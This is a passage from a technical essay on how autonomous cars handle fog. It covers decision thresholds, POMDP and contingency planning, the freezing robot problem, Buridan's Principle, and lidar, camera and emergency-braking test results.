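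Suppose, however, that a look through fog reveals a real obstacle 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the road is clear. On the motorway, an alarm raises p, the probability of an obstacle, from 0.01 to about 0.15, so the car should stop. A clear result lowers p to about 0.001, so it should go on. Allowing for false alarms and misses, the expected loss is about c + 0.0022, where c is the loss from slowing to look. The look is still worth taking if c is below 0.0078. Slowing moderately might keep c below that, but crawling along a motorway at 10 km/h probably would not.

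On the quiet street, the same look is useless because it can't change what the car should do. Even after a clear result, p is 0.00106, just above S, so the car should stop either way. A better look, which missed only 1% of real obstacles, would lower p to about 0.0001 after a clear result, and the car could drive on. Repeating the poor look might not help much, because fog that hid an obstacle the first time would probably hide it again.

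The same calculation can include pulling over. If the manoeuvre carries a risk of 0.004 and standing on the shoulder adds 0.002, the total for pulling over on the motorway is 0.006, which is lower than for either going on or stopping in the lane. If thicker fog hides the shoulder and raises the risk of the manoeuvre to 0.03, pulling over becomes the worst of the three options.

S also grows with time. If S is 0.02 for standing in the motorway lane for ten minutes, and the risk accumulates evenly, S is 0.002 for one minute and 0.06 for half an hour. With p at 0.01, the car should stop if it is expected to move again within five minutes. The right action therefore depends partly on how fast remote assistance responds, which may be unknown when the car has to choose.

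The sum also doesn't show who would be harmed. Much of the risk of continuing falls on a pedestrian ahead, while the risk of stopping falls on the passengers and the driver behind. Somebody at the company has to decide whether these harms are interchangeable, because adding them together assumes that they are.

### Planning with an incomplete view

A real car gets new readings many times a second and can choose again after each one. Engineers often model such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) gives the standard definition. A POMDP has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and probabilities for how each action changes the state. It also has rewards, a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and noisy observations that give only partial information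 about the state.

Since the planner never learns the true state for certain, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, it updates the belief by

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where the sum runs over the old states s, T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and Z is the probability of observing o in s′. The rise from 0.01 to 0.15 after an alarm in the motorway example is one such update. Solving the POMDP means finding a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every belief, taking into account all later observations and choices.

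The planner is attractive for driving in fog because designers don't have to add a special bonus for creeping forward. It works out what the car would do after each thing it might see, so a closer look scores well if it leads to better choices afterwards. The planner scores slowing, stopping and looking on the same scale.

That scale is set in the planner's reward function. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) notes that reward functions for driving often combine several objectives that may contradict each other. S is one of the numbers implicit in such a function. The survey also lists shortcuts that make the computation feasible, such as short planning horizons, few alternative actions, and coarse steps in place of continuous positions and speeds. A short horizon is poorly suited to deciding whether to stop, because the planner may look only seconds ahead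 while a stranded car may stand in the road for half an hour.

Many solvers that run while the car is driving simulate a random sample of possible futures. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) point out in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* that such solvers struggle to handle rare events safely. If p is 0.001 and the solver draws 500 futures at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the obstacle. The planner would then choose as though the lane were certainly empty. Designers can force unlikely obstacles into the sample. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) describes POMDP planners that add imaginary road users behind whatever blocks the view. Somebody must still decide which ones to add. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) concludes that POMDP planners drive less conservatively than worst-case methods but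 do not guarantee safety.

### Keeping a safe stop in reserve

Contingency planning lets the car plan for a favorable outcome as long as it can still respond to a bad one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish reactive planners, which switch to a prepared response after detecting a problem, from proactive ones, which prepare for several outcomes before knowing which will occur. A proactive plan resembles a tree. The car must follow a shared trunk until it can tell the outcomes apart, and then it takes the branch planned for the one that is occurring.

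A reactive planner fails if it detects the problem too late for any braking or steering to prevent the collision. In fog, a car going too fast for its detection range is already too close to avoid any obstacle just out of sight.

Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, apply the tree to doubtful detections like the radar return. An ordinary planner either ignores the object or brakes as if it were certainly there. Their planner computes both plans together and gives the car a first movement that compromises between them, weighted by the probability that the object exists. The car may follow this compromise only while full braking would still stop it short of the object. False detections typically fade within half a second, so waiting briefly can avoid a lot of needless braking. The paper does not include a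 driving test of the method.

How long the car can wait before braking for a possible obstacle depends on its speed. At 78 km/h, with the 0.5 s reaction time and firm braking of the earlier examples, it needs 50 m to stop. If the possible obstacle is 60 m away, the car can travel only 10 m before it has to brake. That takes 0.46 seconds, which is barely long enough for a false detection to fade. At 60 km/h, the car needs only about 31 m to stop and can watch the object for 1.7 seconds before braking. Slowing down in fog therefore gives the car more time to decide and shortens its stopping distance. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the longest time for which a car can keep two options open, and warns that committing too early risks choosing the wrong one.

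Fail-safe trajectories require the car to always have a checked emergency manoeuvre in reserve. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) build every plan from a short intended stretch followed by an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. The software checks the whole plan against everywhere other road users could go. If the plan passes, the car drives the intended stretch while the software prepares the next plan. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous plan, which the software has already checked. A car that starts safe therefore always has a verified way to remain safe, provided the method's assumptions hold.

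The method treats the edge of the sensors' range like the corner of a building, which could hide a vehicle. At each relevant edge, the software assumes a hidden vehicle with any plausible position, direction and speed, up to perhaps 110% of the speed limit. For stationary obstacles, the method amounts to the rule that the car must be able to stop within its known detection range. Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with sensors that reached 50 m in every direction.

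Nyberg and colleagues make planning for hidden vehicles less cautious by taking into account how long nothing has appeared. If a car has watched the mouth of a side street for several seconds and seen nothing emerge, no fast vehicle can have been close to the mouth when the car started watching, so there are fewer possible hidden vehicles to plan for. In their simulation, the car could guarantee avoiding a collision without behaving as if a hidden vehicle were always about to emerge.

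Their method assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, which is a problem in fog. A wall blocks the view completely and has known edges, but detection in fog becomes gradually less reliable over tens of metres, so there is no clear edge behind which to place the hidden vehicles. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it may not apply to the actual driving conditions.

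A second gap is that Orzechowski and colleagues leave out hidden vehicles approaching from behind in the same lane, reasoning that the driver behind would be to blame for a collision. This is reasonable for assigning responsibility. But in the motorway example, S consists entirely of those vehicles, so a plan can pass the check and still end with a lorry hitting the stationary car from behind.

A car can also be in a safe end state while still moving. *SanDRA* (2025) gives the example of a motorway plan that ends with the car following traffic under a cruise controller that provably keeps its distance. In fog this may be better than stopping, as long as the car can detect the vehicle in front and that vehicle does not hit something.

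Some fallbacks need no view of the road. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors. They warn that such methods usually assume the car recognises a fault immediately, but real faults often develop gradually and can make the software switch back and forth between normal driving and fallback. Fog that thickens over half a minute would be a fault of this kind.

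### Why a cautious robot freezes

A planner that accepts only safe paths can end up with none. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this failure in robots moving through crowds and called it the freezing robot problem. A robot predicts where each person will walk, and its predictions become less certain further into the future. If someone's speed is uncertain by half a metre per second, their position four seconds later is uncertain by two metres. With enough people, these zones of possible positions cover the whole floor. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a strange detour, although people are walking through the same crowd without difficulty.

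*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that predicting each person's movements better isn't enough to guarantee a robot a path through a crowd. Even if the robot knows in advance exactly where everybody will walk, their paths leave less of the floor free as more people arrive, and eventually no gap remains. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor. In one cafeteria run, the robot moved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall.

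What the robot had left out was that people make room. Trautman's model therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor for every pair at every moment,

1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the effect. When two paths come close together, the factor becomes small, so the model treats that combination as unlikely. The remaining combinations include ones in which both sides step aside a little. If a person does not give way, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round.

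Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at Caltech. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

A car in fog can freeze for a related reason, since it too rules out every path that might be unsafe. But Trautman's remedy requires the robot and the people around it to see each other. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, whereas a car in fog may not know whether anything is there at all. A stopped car or a fallen branch will not step aside, and it would be reckless to assume that an undetected pedestrian will. The remedy does partly apply to traffic behind, because hazard lights and gradual braking give other drivers a chance to adapt if they can see the car in time.

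Fog also exposes a difficulty in the worst-case rule. If the car reliably detects everything within 30 m, the rule allows it to drive slowly. But if detection is never certain at any distance, an obstacle could be anywhere ahead, and the rule allows no forward movement. Standing still does not satisfy the rule either, because an undetected lorry could be coming from behind. To get the car moving, the designers have to choose an acceptable rate of missed obstacles, which makes the rule depend on a probability.

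### Buridan's Principle and the deadline

Even with a well-chosen threshold, some cases will fall almost exactly on it. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. The name comes from the medieval story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

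The argument assumes that the ass's position after a given time, A(x), changes continuously with its starting position x. The bales are at 0 and 1, and an ass that starts at either bale stays there. Since A cannot jump from 0 to 1, for some starting positions the ass is still between the bales when the time runs out. Lamport applies this to a driver at a railway crossing without gates. A driver who arrives early enough crosses before the train and one who arrives late waits, so there must be arrival times in between for which the car is on the track when the train comes.

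Lamport argues that giving the driver a default, such as stopping when in doubt, doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must still decide whether there is doubt. Adding randomness doesn't solve it either, since a random nudge is as likely to push someone into indecision as out of it. The mathematical argument assumes continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* notes that some reasonable models mixing discrete and continuous quantities allow a perfect decision device, so continuity has to be shown for each model.

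The literal version of the problem is tiny for a car's computer. Suppose the software must approve each further stretch of driving by a deadline, and the car brakes if no approval arrives. An approval that arrives exactly at the deadline could leave a circuit stuck between "yes" and "no". Lamport explains that in a well-designed circuit, the chance of staying stuck falls exponentially with the time allowed. If every extra microsecond cut that chance tenfold, ten microseconds would make it ten billion times smaller, and a car at 78 km/h moves only about 0.2 mm in that time. Braking by default at a deadline is therefore sound engineering, though not an absolute guarantee.

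The more serious danger is software that keeps switching between decisions. If the estimate of p fluctuates around S, the car may brake, release the brakes and brake again, or start to pull over and give up halfway across the line. Lamport describes human drivers at the crossing switching between brake and accelerator in much the same way. One remedy is to use two thresholds. On the motorway, the car could begin its stop when p rises above 0.02 and cancel it only if p falls below 0.005. It will sometimes finish a stop that it could have abandoned, but this does little harm because both choices are about equally good close to the threshold. At p = 0.021, the expected loss from going on is only 0.001 greater than from stopping. The car must still be able to interrupt the manoeuvre in response to strong new evidence, as the Cruise dragging showed.

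Lamport's other example suggests a default. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road must pass it on the left or the right. At constant speed, the car will hit the tree from some starting positions. If the driver slows down more the closer the car is to hitting the tree, the car always stops in time. Speed is continuous, so the driver can adjust it without first choosing a side. A car in fog can also begin to slow at the first weak sensor return. It may then stop before its software has selected an action. Lamport accepts this as a small risk because nothing is about to hit the driver at the tree, but on a motorway another vehicle might hit the stopped car.

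### Fixed defaults, judgement and the case for stopping

A fixed default is easy to test, and other drivers and emergency crews can learn what to expect. It also doesn't depend on an estimate of p, which may be badly wrong in fog. If the software on the motorway estimates p at 0.01 when the true value is 0.05, it drives on even though the expected harm is two and a half times that of stopping.

However, one default cannot suit every road. For a hundred doubtful returns, each with p = 0.01, the total expected harm on the quiet street is 0.1 if the car always stops and 1 if it always goes on. On the motorway, always stopping raises the total to 2. Lamport makes a similar point about the crossing, where a driver who always waits for the train would wait even if it were not due for another hour.

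A sensible compromise is to make most of the judgements in advance. Engineers have time to work out expected costs and choose a default for each type of road and density of fog, so the car only has to recognise which situation it is in. They can then test the defaults with worst-case methods. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) searches for the legal movement of a hidden vehicle that leaves the car worst off even after the car's best response. A strict check can also reject a plan while the car is driving, even if that plan has the lowest expected cost. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe trajectory with it, and checks that trajectory against worst-case movements by other road users. Zheng and colleagues also favour combining expected costs with worst-case checks. The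 combination still needs a value for S, because a check that looks only ahead will approve almost any stop.

Whether stopping should be the default is disputed. Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping does not guarantee safety in complex, time-critical settings. They point out that the usual reasoning, that less movement means less risk, assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Koopman and Widen add that a car can reduce its own risk of crashing by stopping and still increase the risk to society, for instance by delaying a fire engine.

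Koopman and Widen trace part of the problem to how safety standards define their terms. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronic systems, a hazard comes from a malfunction and harm means injury to people. A car that blocks a fire engine while working as designed has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 also covers dangerous behaviour caused by limited sensors or incomplete requirements, but still treats crashes as the main source of loss. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, covers a wider range of losses and the risk of the vehicle as a whole. In the worked example, S would then also include the harm from delayed ambulances and blocked traffic.

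There are still good arguments for stopping. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and braking in a straight line requires less from the sensors than any other way of ending a trip. A stop is also easier to undo than a collision, and it gives remote staff time to look. Expecting a car to keep moving because it might be in the way would make it more likely to drive when its sensors cannot detect what is ahead, and it could injure or kill a pedestrian. These arguments seem decisive to me on a city street at 30 km/h, where following drivers have time to react.

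They are much weaker on a motorway in fog, because the drivers behind cannot see well either. There, the car should slow early and leave the road while it can still find an exit or a shoulder, because that is the first option it loses as the fog thickens. If it waits until it can see almost nothing, it may only be able to stop in the lane.

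## Laboratory and test-track experiments on detecting obstacles

The speed table for fog assumed that a lidar loses range exactly as the equations predict. Researchers can check this in a fog-filled hall by moving a target away from the sensor until it no longer appears in the data. They can also test detection software on recordings of bad weather, or drive a whole car at a dummy and see whether it stops. The braking results in this section come from driver assistance systems, so they apply only partly to driverless cars, which often have more sensors.

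### Sensors in artificial and natural fog

In a fog chamber, nozzles fill a closed hall with fine droplets while an instrument measures how much light passes through. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes a procedure in which the fog thins so that the optical range rises from about 10 m to more than 300 m within roughly ten minutes. A single run therefore covers many fog densities.

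Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four car lidars in a fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand in France. A person carried a half-metre board on a pole along the chamber, and the researchers noted the last distance at which each lidar detected it. When the optical range was below 40 m, the lidars stopped detecting even a board that reflects 90% of the light well before it was 25 m away.

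Two of these lidars can detect an 80% reflective target at 120 m in clear air. The fog equation reduces this to about 22 m at an optical range of 40 m, which agrees well with the measurements. With 22 m of warning, a car on a dry road could drive no faster than 49 km/h and still stop in time. The real limit is probably lower, because the boards had become wet and slightly shiny and always faced the sensor. Bijelic and colleagues therefore treat their distances as upper bounds.

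More laser power extended lidar range in dense fog but risked overloading the detector in clear air. At an optical range of about 13 m, all four lidars did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones, but in thinner fog they did as well or better with small droplets.

Most things on a road reflect far less than 90% of the light that hits them. Kim, Park and Kim (2023) tested lidar on signs made of different materials in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*. They drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past square signs, 60 cm across, at a Korean proving ground that can produce rain and fog over a real road. They made five drives for each combination of weather and distance, up to 50 m.

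| Test | Weather | Target | Result for the lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijelic and colleagues | Fog, optical range below 40 m | Board reflecting 90% of light | Lost well before 25 m |
| Kim and colleagues | Fog, 50 m | Retroreflective sign | 74% of its clear-air points left at 50 m |
| Kim and colleagues | Fog, 50 m | Aluminium sign | Losses begin at 30 m |
| Kim and colleagues | Fog, 50 m | Steel sign | Losses begin at 20–30 m |
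| Kim and colleagues | Rain, 40 mm an hour | Aluminium sign | Losses begin at 30 m |
| Kim and colleagues | Rain, 20 mm an hour | Black sheet | No points, even at 10 m |

The result for the black sheet is worrying because it gave only a weak echo in clear air. A dark coat may reflect more than the sheet, but a lidar's range for a road sign is clearly a poor guide to its range for a pedestrian. Oddly, light rain of 10 mm an hour made the sheet easier to detect at distances up to 30 m. Kim and colleagues attributed this to droplets on its surface, which temporarily reflected more light.

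*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* used an adult dummy at eight distances between 3 and 44 m, in fog with an optical range of 20 m or 6 m and in rain of 16 or 98 mm an hour. Two design choices favour the sensors. The researchers counted the dummy as detected by radar if it produced a single recurring point, which could equally come from a bollard, while lidar needed ten. They also measured the lidar's false echoes in the empty hall and subtracted them, which a car on the road cannot do because it has no recording of the same fog without the pedestrian. In the heaviest rain, the radar reported more points than expected out to 15 m, so some of its apparent detections may have been water.

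The length of the hall limits what such tests can measure. The hall in Clermont-Ferrand is 30 m long, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which compared cameras there. Tests in that hall can measure a sensor's range only if fog reduces it to less than 30 m, but a car at 78 km/h needs 50 m to stop. The camera tests also relied on the car's own high beams for light, which is closer to driving through fog at night than by day.

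*LIBRE* (2020) tested different lidars on a moving car in a Japanese chamber with a 200 m track, fog with an optical range of 10 to 80 m, and a lamp as bright as the midday sun. The bright-light test came straight after the rain test so that wet surfaces would add reflections. The artificial rain was a poor imitation because the lidars recorded the sprinkler jets as vertical pillars. A Korean proving ground makes its fog with glycerin, whose droplets may scatter light differently from water droplets even at the same optical range.

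*REHEARSE-3D* (2025) used sprinklers to make rain on an outdoor track, with targets placed 10 to 112 m away. It also measured the size of the drops so that others can check how realistic the rain was.

*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in real weather. Radars, lidars and cameras were left pointing at fixed targets up to 250 m away between January 2022 and March 2024. Visibility fell below 1,000 m for 206 hours, about 1% of that time. In several cases the sensors' performance varied with the optical range or the rate of rainfall. But water on the sensor windows and targets also affected the results, and the weather varied across the site.

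Smith and colleagues conclude that it is hard to name a weather value beyond which a sensor becomes unreliable. This is a problem for a company that wants to set a minimum visibility in its operational design domain, because its sensors may have different detection ranges in two fogs with the same optical range.

Performance in fog also varies greatly between lidar sensors. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, one lidar began to register false echoes from the air when visibility fell below 2,500 m, and another did so below 800 m. A third registered almost none at any visibility.

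### Detection software on bad-weather data

Even if a lidar returns ten points from a pedestrian, the software may fail to detect the pedestrian. To test software, researchers run it on recorded data and compare the boxes it draws around objects with boxes that people have drawn. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

A box drawn by the software counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area or volume the two boxes share, divided by the total they cover together, and the threshold is often 0.5. The software also gives each box a confidence score. When researchers include boxes with lower scores, they count fewer missed objects but more false alarms. Average precision combines the results across all confidence thresholds into one number.

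Suppose a scene contains four cars and the software draws five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, and the software never finds the fourth car. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 at the first and second boxes and 0.75 at the fourth, where the third car is found. The missed car contributes 0. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69.

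Average precision does not take into account when a detector finds an obstacle. For example, a car driving at 78 km/h towards a stopped van could have either of two detectors that each find the van in half the images taken over the last 60 m and raise no false alarms. Both would have an average precision of 0.5. The first finds the van in every second image from the start, so the car can begin braking early enough to stop if its tracking software keeps track of the van between detections. The second finds nothing until the van is 30 m away and then finds it in every image, so the car hits the van at about 56 km/h.

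The overlap rule can also penalise errors that hardly matter for braking. For a car 4.5 m long, a box placed 1.5 m too far along the lane just reaches an overlap of 0.5. A box placed 2 m too far along counts as a miss, even though a driverless car would still brake for it.

In 2020, Bijelic and a larger group published *Seeing Through Fog*, a dataset recorded over about 10,000 km in northern Europe with cameras, lidar and radar. Foggy recordings were so scarce that the group trained its detector only on clear-weather data and tested it in fog and snow. The detector gave more weight to whichever sensor's data contained more information at that moment.

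Recent work has turned to 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Much of this work uses K-Radar, a dataset of 58 sequences recorded in various kinds of weather. Researchers usually sort these by weather type, but a camera may still have a clear view on a snowy drive. *RAF* (2026), which presents a method for weighting each sensor by its reliability, therefore sorts them by what the camera could see. The image is clean in 21 sequences and partly blocked in 28. In the other nine, snow, rain or fog hides everything.

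Those nine sequences come closest to showing what happens when the car relies on its other sensors, but nine is a small sample. The scores also cover only saloon cars, so they give no direct evidence about detecting pedestrians.

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also points out that many tests use the same kinds of weather for training and testing. A good score then shows only that a detector works in fog like the fog it was trained on. A robotaxi company needs to know how the detector will perform in the first sandstorm or the thickest fog of the year.

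Simulation lets researchers run the same detector on the same scene with and without fog. Panwar and colleagues provide camera and lidar data for each moment in clear air and in three densities of fog. They left the radar data unchanged, so any fusion score from this dataset rests on the assumption that fog doesn't degrade radar.

*A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* compares a simulated lidar with a real one. In rain, the simulated signal loss was off by about 16% on average when the drop sizes matched the real ones, and by about 32% when they followed a standard textbook distribution. In fog, the error was about 14%. Errors of this size seem tolerable for estimating range. A larger weakness is that a simulation of the air alone omits wet lenses, dirty windows and sensor faults.

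For end-to-end models, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path, researchers can score the path instead of the detection boxes, which is a closer measure of whether the car would hit something. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports an average collision rate of 0.08% for one such model on clear images, and 0.16% to 0.17% with simulated snow, rain or fog. An earlier model, SparseDrive, had a rate of 0.30% to 0.36% in the same simulated weather.

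These rates look small partly because most recorded moments contain nothing to hit. The test is also "open-loop", meaning the software checks each planned path against a recording but the car never follows it. Even if a late reaction would bring the car too close to an obstacle, the next image still shows what the original driver saw. The doubling in bad weather is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

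*The Constant Eye* (2026) used an image generator to change the light and weather in driving scenes while leaving the road layout almost untouched. Several end-to-end models proved fragile, and the changed appearance must have been the cause. The paper's remedy is to pass the images through a large, pretrained vision network that stays fixed while the planner learns. This may well help when a wet road merely looks unfamiliar, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian whom fog has hidden from the camera.

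When the model controls a real car, its actions change the input it receives next. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes such tests with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and wet roads. The programme included over 740 test runs, most of them on recorded data or with the car's hardware in a laboratory. Each natural condition got three runs on the full route. Three runs can expose a serious weakness, but they are too few to rule one out, because a model that failed on half its drives would still complete three in a row one time in eight.

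### Whole cars on test tracks

Track tests of automatic emergency braking measure whether the car hits the target, which is the result that matters most. The cars in the tests below have driver assistance systems, which brake when the human driver has failed to, so their makers tune them to act late and avoid false alarms. A driverless car should begin slowing much earlier.

In *Rained Out*, the American motoring association AAA reports testing cars in simulated moderate to heavy rain. Cars approaching a stopped vehicle hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph and, according to ABC News' *Don't rely on safety systems in cars during bad weather* (2021), in a third of runs at 35 mph.

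The rain came from a nozzle above the windscreen. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, no water reached the road or the tyres, so the cars braked on a dry surface and stopped in a shorter distance than they would have in real rain. But a constant spray over the whole windscreen may obscure a camera's view more than most showers do. The test shows how much these systems depend on a camera behind the glass, but its collision rates do not apply to any particular rainfall. Stamping windscreens with a mixture of insects, dirt and water had no overall effect.

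Darkness is easier to reproduce, and cars have improved in night tests. In 2019, AAA ran four cars at a pedestrian dummy at night, and none warned the driver or braked in any of the 16 runs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), gave its top grade to four of the 23 vehicles in its first night test. One of the four was the Ford Mustang Mach-E, whose cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, so a car with the top grade can still drive into a parked car on a motorway.

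AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the 2019 test with newer versions of the same four models. Each car drove at 40 km/h on a dry, unlit track with low beams while an adult dummy crossed at walking pace. The table shows how many times in five runs each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
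|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | 18 | 12 | 13 |

AAA also recorded the distance at which each system first warned the driver, a rough measure of its detection range. In tests at the same speed with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Accord warned at about 18 m by day. At night it warned at 7 to 11 m in three runs and gave no warning in the other two. The Camry warned at about 22 m both by day and at night.

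A car braking at about 1 g, the strongest braking in most of these runs, needs a little over 6 m to stop from 40 km/h and about 14 m from 60 km/h. If the Accord first recognised the dummy when it gave its warning, none of its night-time detections would have been early enough for the car to stop from 60 km/h.

In the daytime runs, the Tesla always warned the driver at 24 to 27 m but never applied the brakes. As the test required, the driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning, and the car slowed gently through its electric motor. It narrowly avoided the dummy in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. Because the system had detected the dummy in good time even in the runs that ended in a collision, counting collisions alone can't show which part of a system failed.

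With only five runs per condition, chance can also affect the results a lot. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five on average would still complete five runs without a collision about a third of the time. The Tesla's better score at night may be due to chance.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied the street lighting and the pedestrian dummy's clothes over 167 runs at 40 km/h. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of runs overall. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs. All three systems used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars with high collision rates had radar.

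When the dummy wore black and the street was unlit, switching from low to high beams raised the Mazda's average speed reduction from 30% to 68%. Street lighting of 20 lux, the level that US guidance recommends for crossings, raised it to 84%. But with reflective strips on the dummy's joints and limbs, neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed at all, whatever the lighting. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate fragments instead of one body.

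The researchers stopped testing a condition once its outcome was clear, so the overall percentages depend partly on how many runs each condition received. The gap between the Subaru and the other two is far too large for this to explain.

Reflective clothing may have the opposite effect on a driverless car with lidar. In the Korean tests, the retroreflective sign was the only target that stayed detectable in every kind of weather. A road worker's vest should therefore return a strong echo even in fog, though the software must still recognise the wearer as a person, or at least as something to stop for. The results for a dummy in reflective clothes tell us little about driverless cars with lidar until someone repeats the test with such a car.

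Kidd and Spivey also worry that a standard dummy encourages manufacturers to build systems that recognise that particular dummy. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, now varies its standard scenarios. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* reports how a production radar and camera perform under the 2026 protocol when researchers change the target's speed or position, add clutter or test at night. It gives the distance at which the sensors detect the target and the errors in their measurements of its position and speed. Detection distance is more useful here than a pass or fail because it can be used directly in the stopping equation.

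Fog tests of this kind would be especially useful. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) estimates a lidar detection range of 17 to 19 m for two heavy-fog recordings made from real vehicles. On a dry road, with the half-second reaction time and firm braking used earlier, a car could stop within that range from speeds of up to about 42 to 45 km/h. However, the estimate comes from the lidar data, not from a braking test.

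Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, describes driving in snow, trials on closed courses and simulation of rare weather, but gives no figures for the results. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026) reports that the four-year European project had a budget of €9.7 million and presented its results in August 2026.

In a convincing track test, a driverless car would approach a dummy in dark clothes through fog of measured density, at a speed set by its own software. Showing with 95% confidence that the car hits the dummy in fewer than one run in a hundred would take about 300 independent runs without a collision, and those runs would cover only one target in one density of fog.

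## Experiments on whether a car can tell that it sees badly

The safe speeds calculated earlier for each density of fog help a driverless car only if it can estimate its own detection range well. On those figures, if its software assumes that the lidar reaches 63 m when fog has cut its range to 31 m, the car may drive at 89 km/h where it should keep to 60 km/h.

A car can't judge how well it sees from an empty list of detected objects, because a working sensor on a clear road and a blind sensor produce the same list. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), the rate at which a detector missed vehicles rose from 4% on clean images to 97% under the heaviest noise. If the chance of an obstacle ahead is 1% beforehand, and false alarms are ignored, an empty list lowers that chance to 0.04% with a clean image but only to 0.97% with the noisiest one.

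The experiments below tested software on recorded, staged or simulated scenes. Their methods could be used in both driver assistance and automated driving systems, but no driverless car in these experiments acted on a warning from the software on a public road.

### Measuring visibility from the car

Most lidar software discards echoes from fog as noise. About 14 times a second, Lee's method uses them to estimate the extinction coefficient σ and, from that, a maximum detection range. In the two heavy-fog recordings mentioned earlier, the estimated σ was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which corresponds to an optical range of about 14 m. Across a set of test scenarios, the estimated maximum range differed from the distance at which the lidar first detected an object by 2 m on average.

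An error of 2 m matters at such short range. If the car estimates 18 m and the true range is 16 m, it drives at 43 km/h instead of 40 and hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h. The car should therefore subtract a margin of more than 2 m from its estimate, since many individual errors exceed the average. It also learns little about a thicker bank of fog further up the road, because the fog's echoes come mainly from the air close to the car.

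Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes a similar real-time measure for its driverless cars. The company developed the measure with data from dedicated visibility instruments. The cars also use raindrops on their sensor windows to classify the weather. Waymo combines the readings into a fog map of the city, which could warn a car about a fog bank that another car has already entered. The post gives no error figures.

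Cameras are harder to use for this. Fog usually lowers contrast, but in the hall tests of *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, daytime images had more contrast in fog than in dry air because the fog spread the brightness values over a wider range. A rule that treats low contrast as a sign of fog would have failed there. The review *Visibility Enhancement and Fog Detection* concludes that image methods work in light fog but give no valid output in dense fog, and that some work only by day. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) report that their camera-only weather estimators could not isolate fog.

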